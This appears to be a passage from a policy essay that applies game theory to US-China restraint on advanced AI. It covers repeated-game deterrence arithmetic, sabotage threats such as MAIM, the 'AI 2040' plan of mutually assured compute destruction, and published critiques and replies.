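A treaty needs less enforcement if its members would rather keep it than break it. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If this is right, the main task is to assure each country that the other is also holding back. In Schelling's table, too, waiting was the best response to a rival that waited.

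RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a less hopeful result with its simplest model, a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country has reason to commit sabotage whether or not the other does, so both do. The later models add repeated play, preemptive strikes and the arrival of "wonder weapons".

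Repetition can make restraint worthwhile, but only if both countries think the contest is likely enough to continue. Suppose each gets 3 points a year when both hold back and 1 when they sabotage each other, while a country that sabotages a restrained rival gets 5 and the rival gets 0. After any sabotage, both sabotage each other every year. If the contest has a 90 per cent chance of continuing each year, lasting restraint gives a country an expected total of 30 points and sabotage gives it 14. If the chance is only 40 per cent, restraint gives it 5 and sabotage about 5.7. The two totals are equal at 50 per cent.

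These figures are invented, but they show why nuclear deterrence matters even to an agreement that never mentions it. Secure arsenals make it likely that both countries will still be able to punish a violation next year. A weapon that could disarm either country would end the repeated game and remove much of the reason for restraint. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore easier to accept while nuclear deterrence is secure, or if both governments fear losing control of AI more than they want to win.

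### A treaty backed by destruction

*AI 2040*, a plan published by AI Futures Project in 2026, combines an agreement with a threat much like MAIM's. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, and the two countries deliberately set up "mutually assured compute destruction". Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China's would be in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them encrypted messages.

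This could reduce the danger of nuclear war because China could punish a violation without bombing American territory, and withholding a message would not require a bomb at all. China would therefore have less reason to fear nuclear retaliation than it would with ordinary sabotage, so this form of enforcement might still work for a country whose arsenal was losing value. However, a cheater could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, leaving bombing as the only option.

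Forethought also doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Under MAD, the United States refrains from attacking Russia because Russia would strike back. Fear of losing its own data centres would likewise discourage China from destroying American ones. The plan works only if both governments remain convinced that a rapid, uncontrolled intelligence recursion would be worse than losing much of their economies.

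The plan allows countries to keep building computers, so delay makes the threat more important and harder to carry out in time. By Forethought's account, the plan's designers estimate that ten times as much computing power would make a recursion about five times faster. The world would have about 100 times as much by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. A recursion that would once have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the bombing without human approval, which would recreate the dangers of a dead hand. It leans towards banning new chips and chip factories instead, while developers slowly improve the software.

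*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives the two governments no procedure for settling disputes before they resort to destruction. In the scenario, when they disagree about a new training method, their presidents threaten and shout at each other until they compromise. The critic adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and invited better proposals.

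### From sabotage to a treaty

Supporters of MAIM can answer that governments will not accept limits until they have something to fear. Suppose the United States values winning the AI race at 100 and an agreement at 50. If it thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it will refuse to negotiate. If the threat of Chinese sabotage cuts that chance to 40 per cent, an agreement becomes the better choice. Wildeford and Delaney interpret MAIM this way, as a path to a negotiated slowdown that preserves the balance of power, though they doubt that events would follow that path.

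Rehman and colleagues criticized the threat as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the country seeking total dominance is the coercive one and that its rivals are defending themselves. They defend the motive behind the threat but do not show that the threat will produce a treaty. A frightened government may move its project underground or race faster instead.

Countries could also put pressure on rivals without threatening sabotage. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that limits both countries. Slowing a rival by restricting its supplies would carry much less risk of nuclear war than attacking its data centres. But this works best for a country that controls something its rival needs, and China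 would have to find its own way to pressure the United States.

Mazarr's proposal that countries promise never to attack a rival's AI project would remove the pressure that MAIM is supposed to create. Each country could keep some of that pressure by promising to refrain only while the other obeyed agreed limits. Inspectors could then look for a specific violation, and the accused government would have time to answer before anyone attacked. Sabotage would be easier to justify as a punishment for breaking a treaty than as a way to obtain one. But a country that sabotaged a nuclear-armed violator would still need a reason to expect that the violator would not retaliate.
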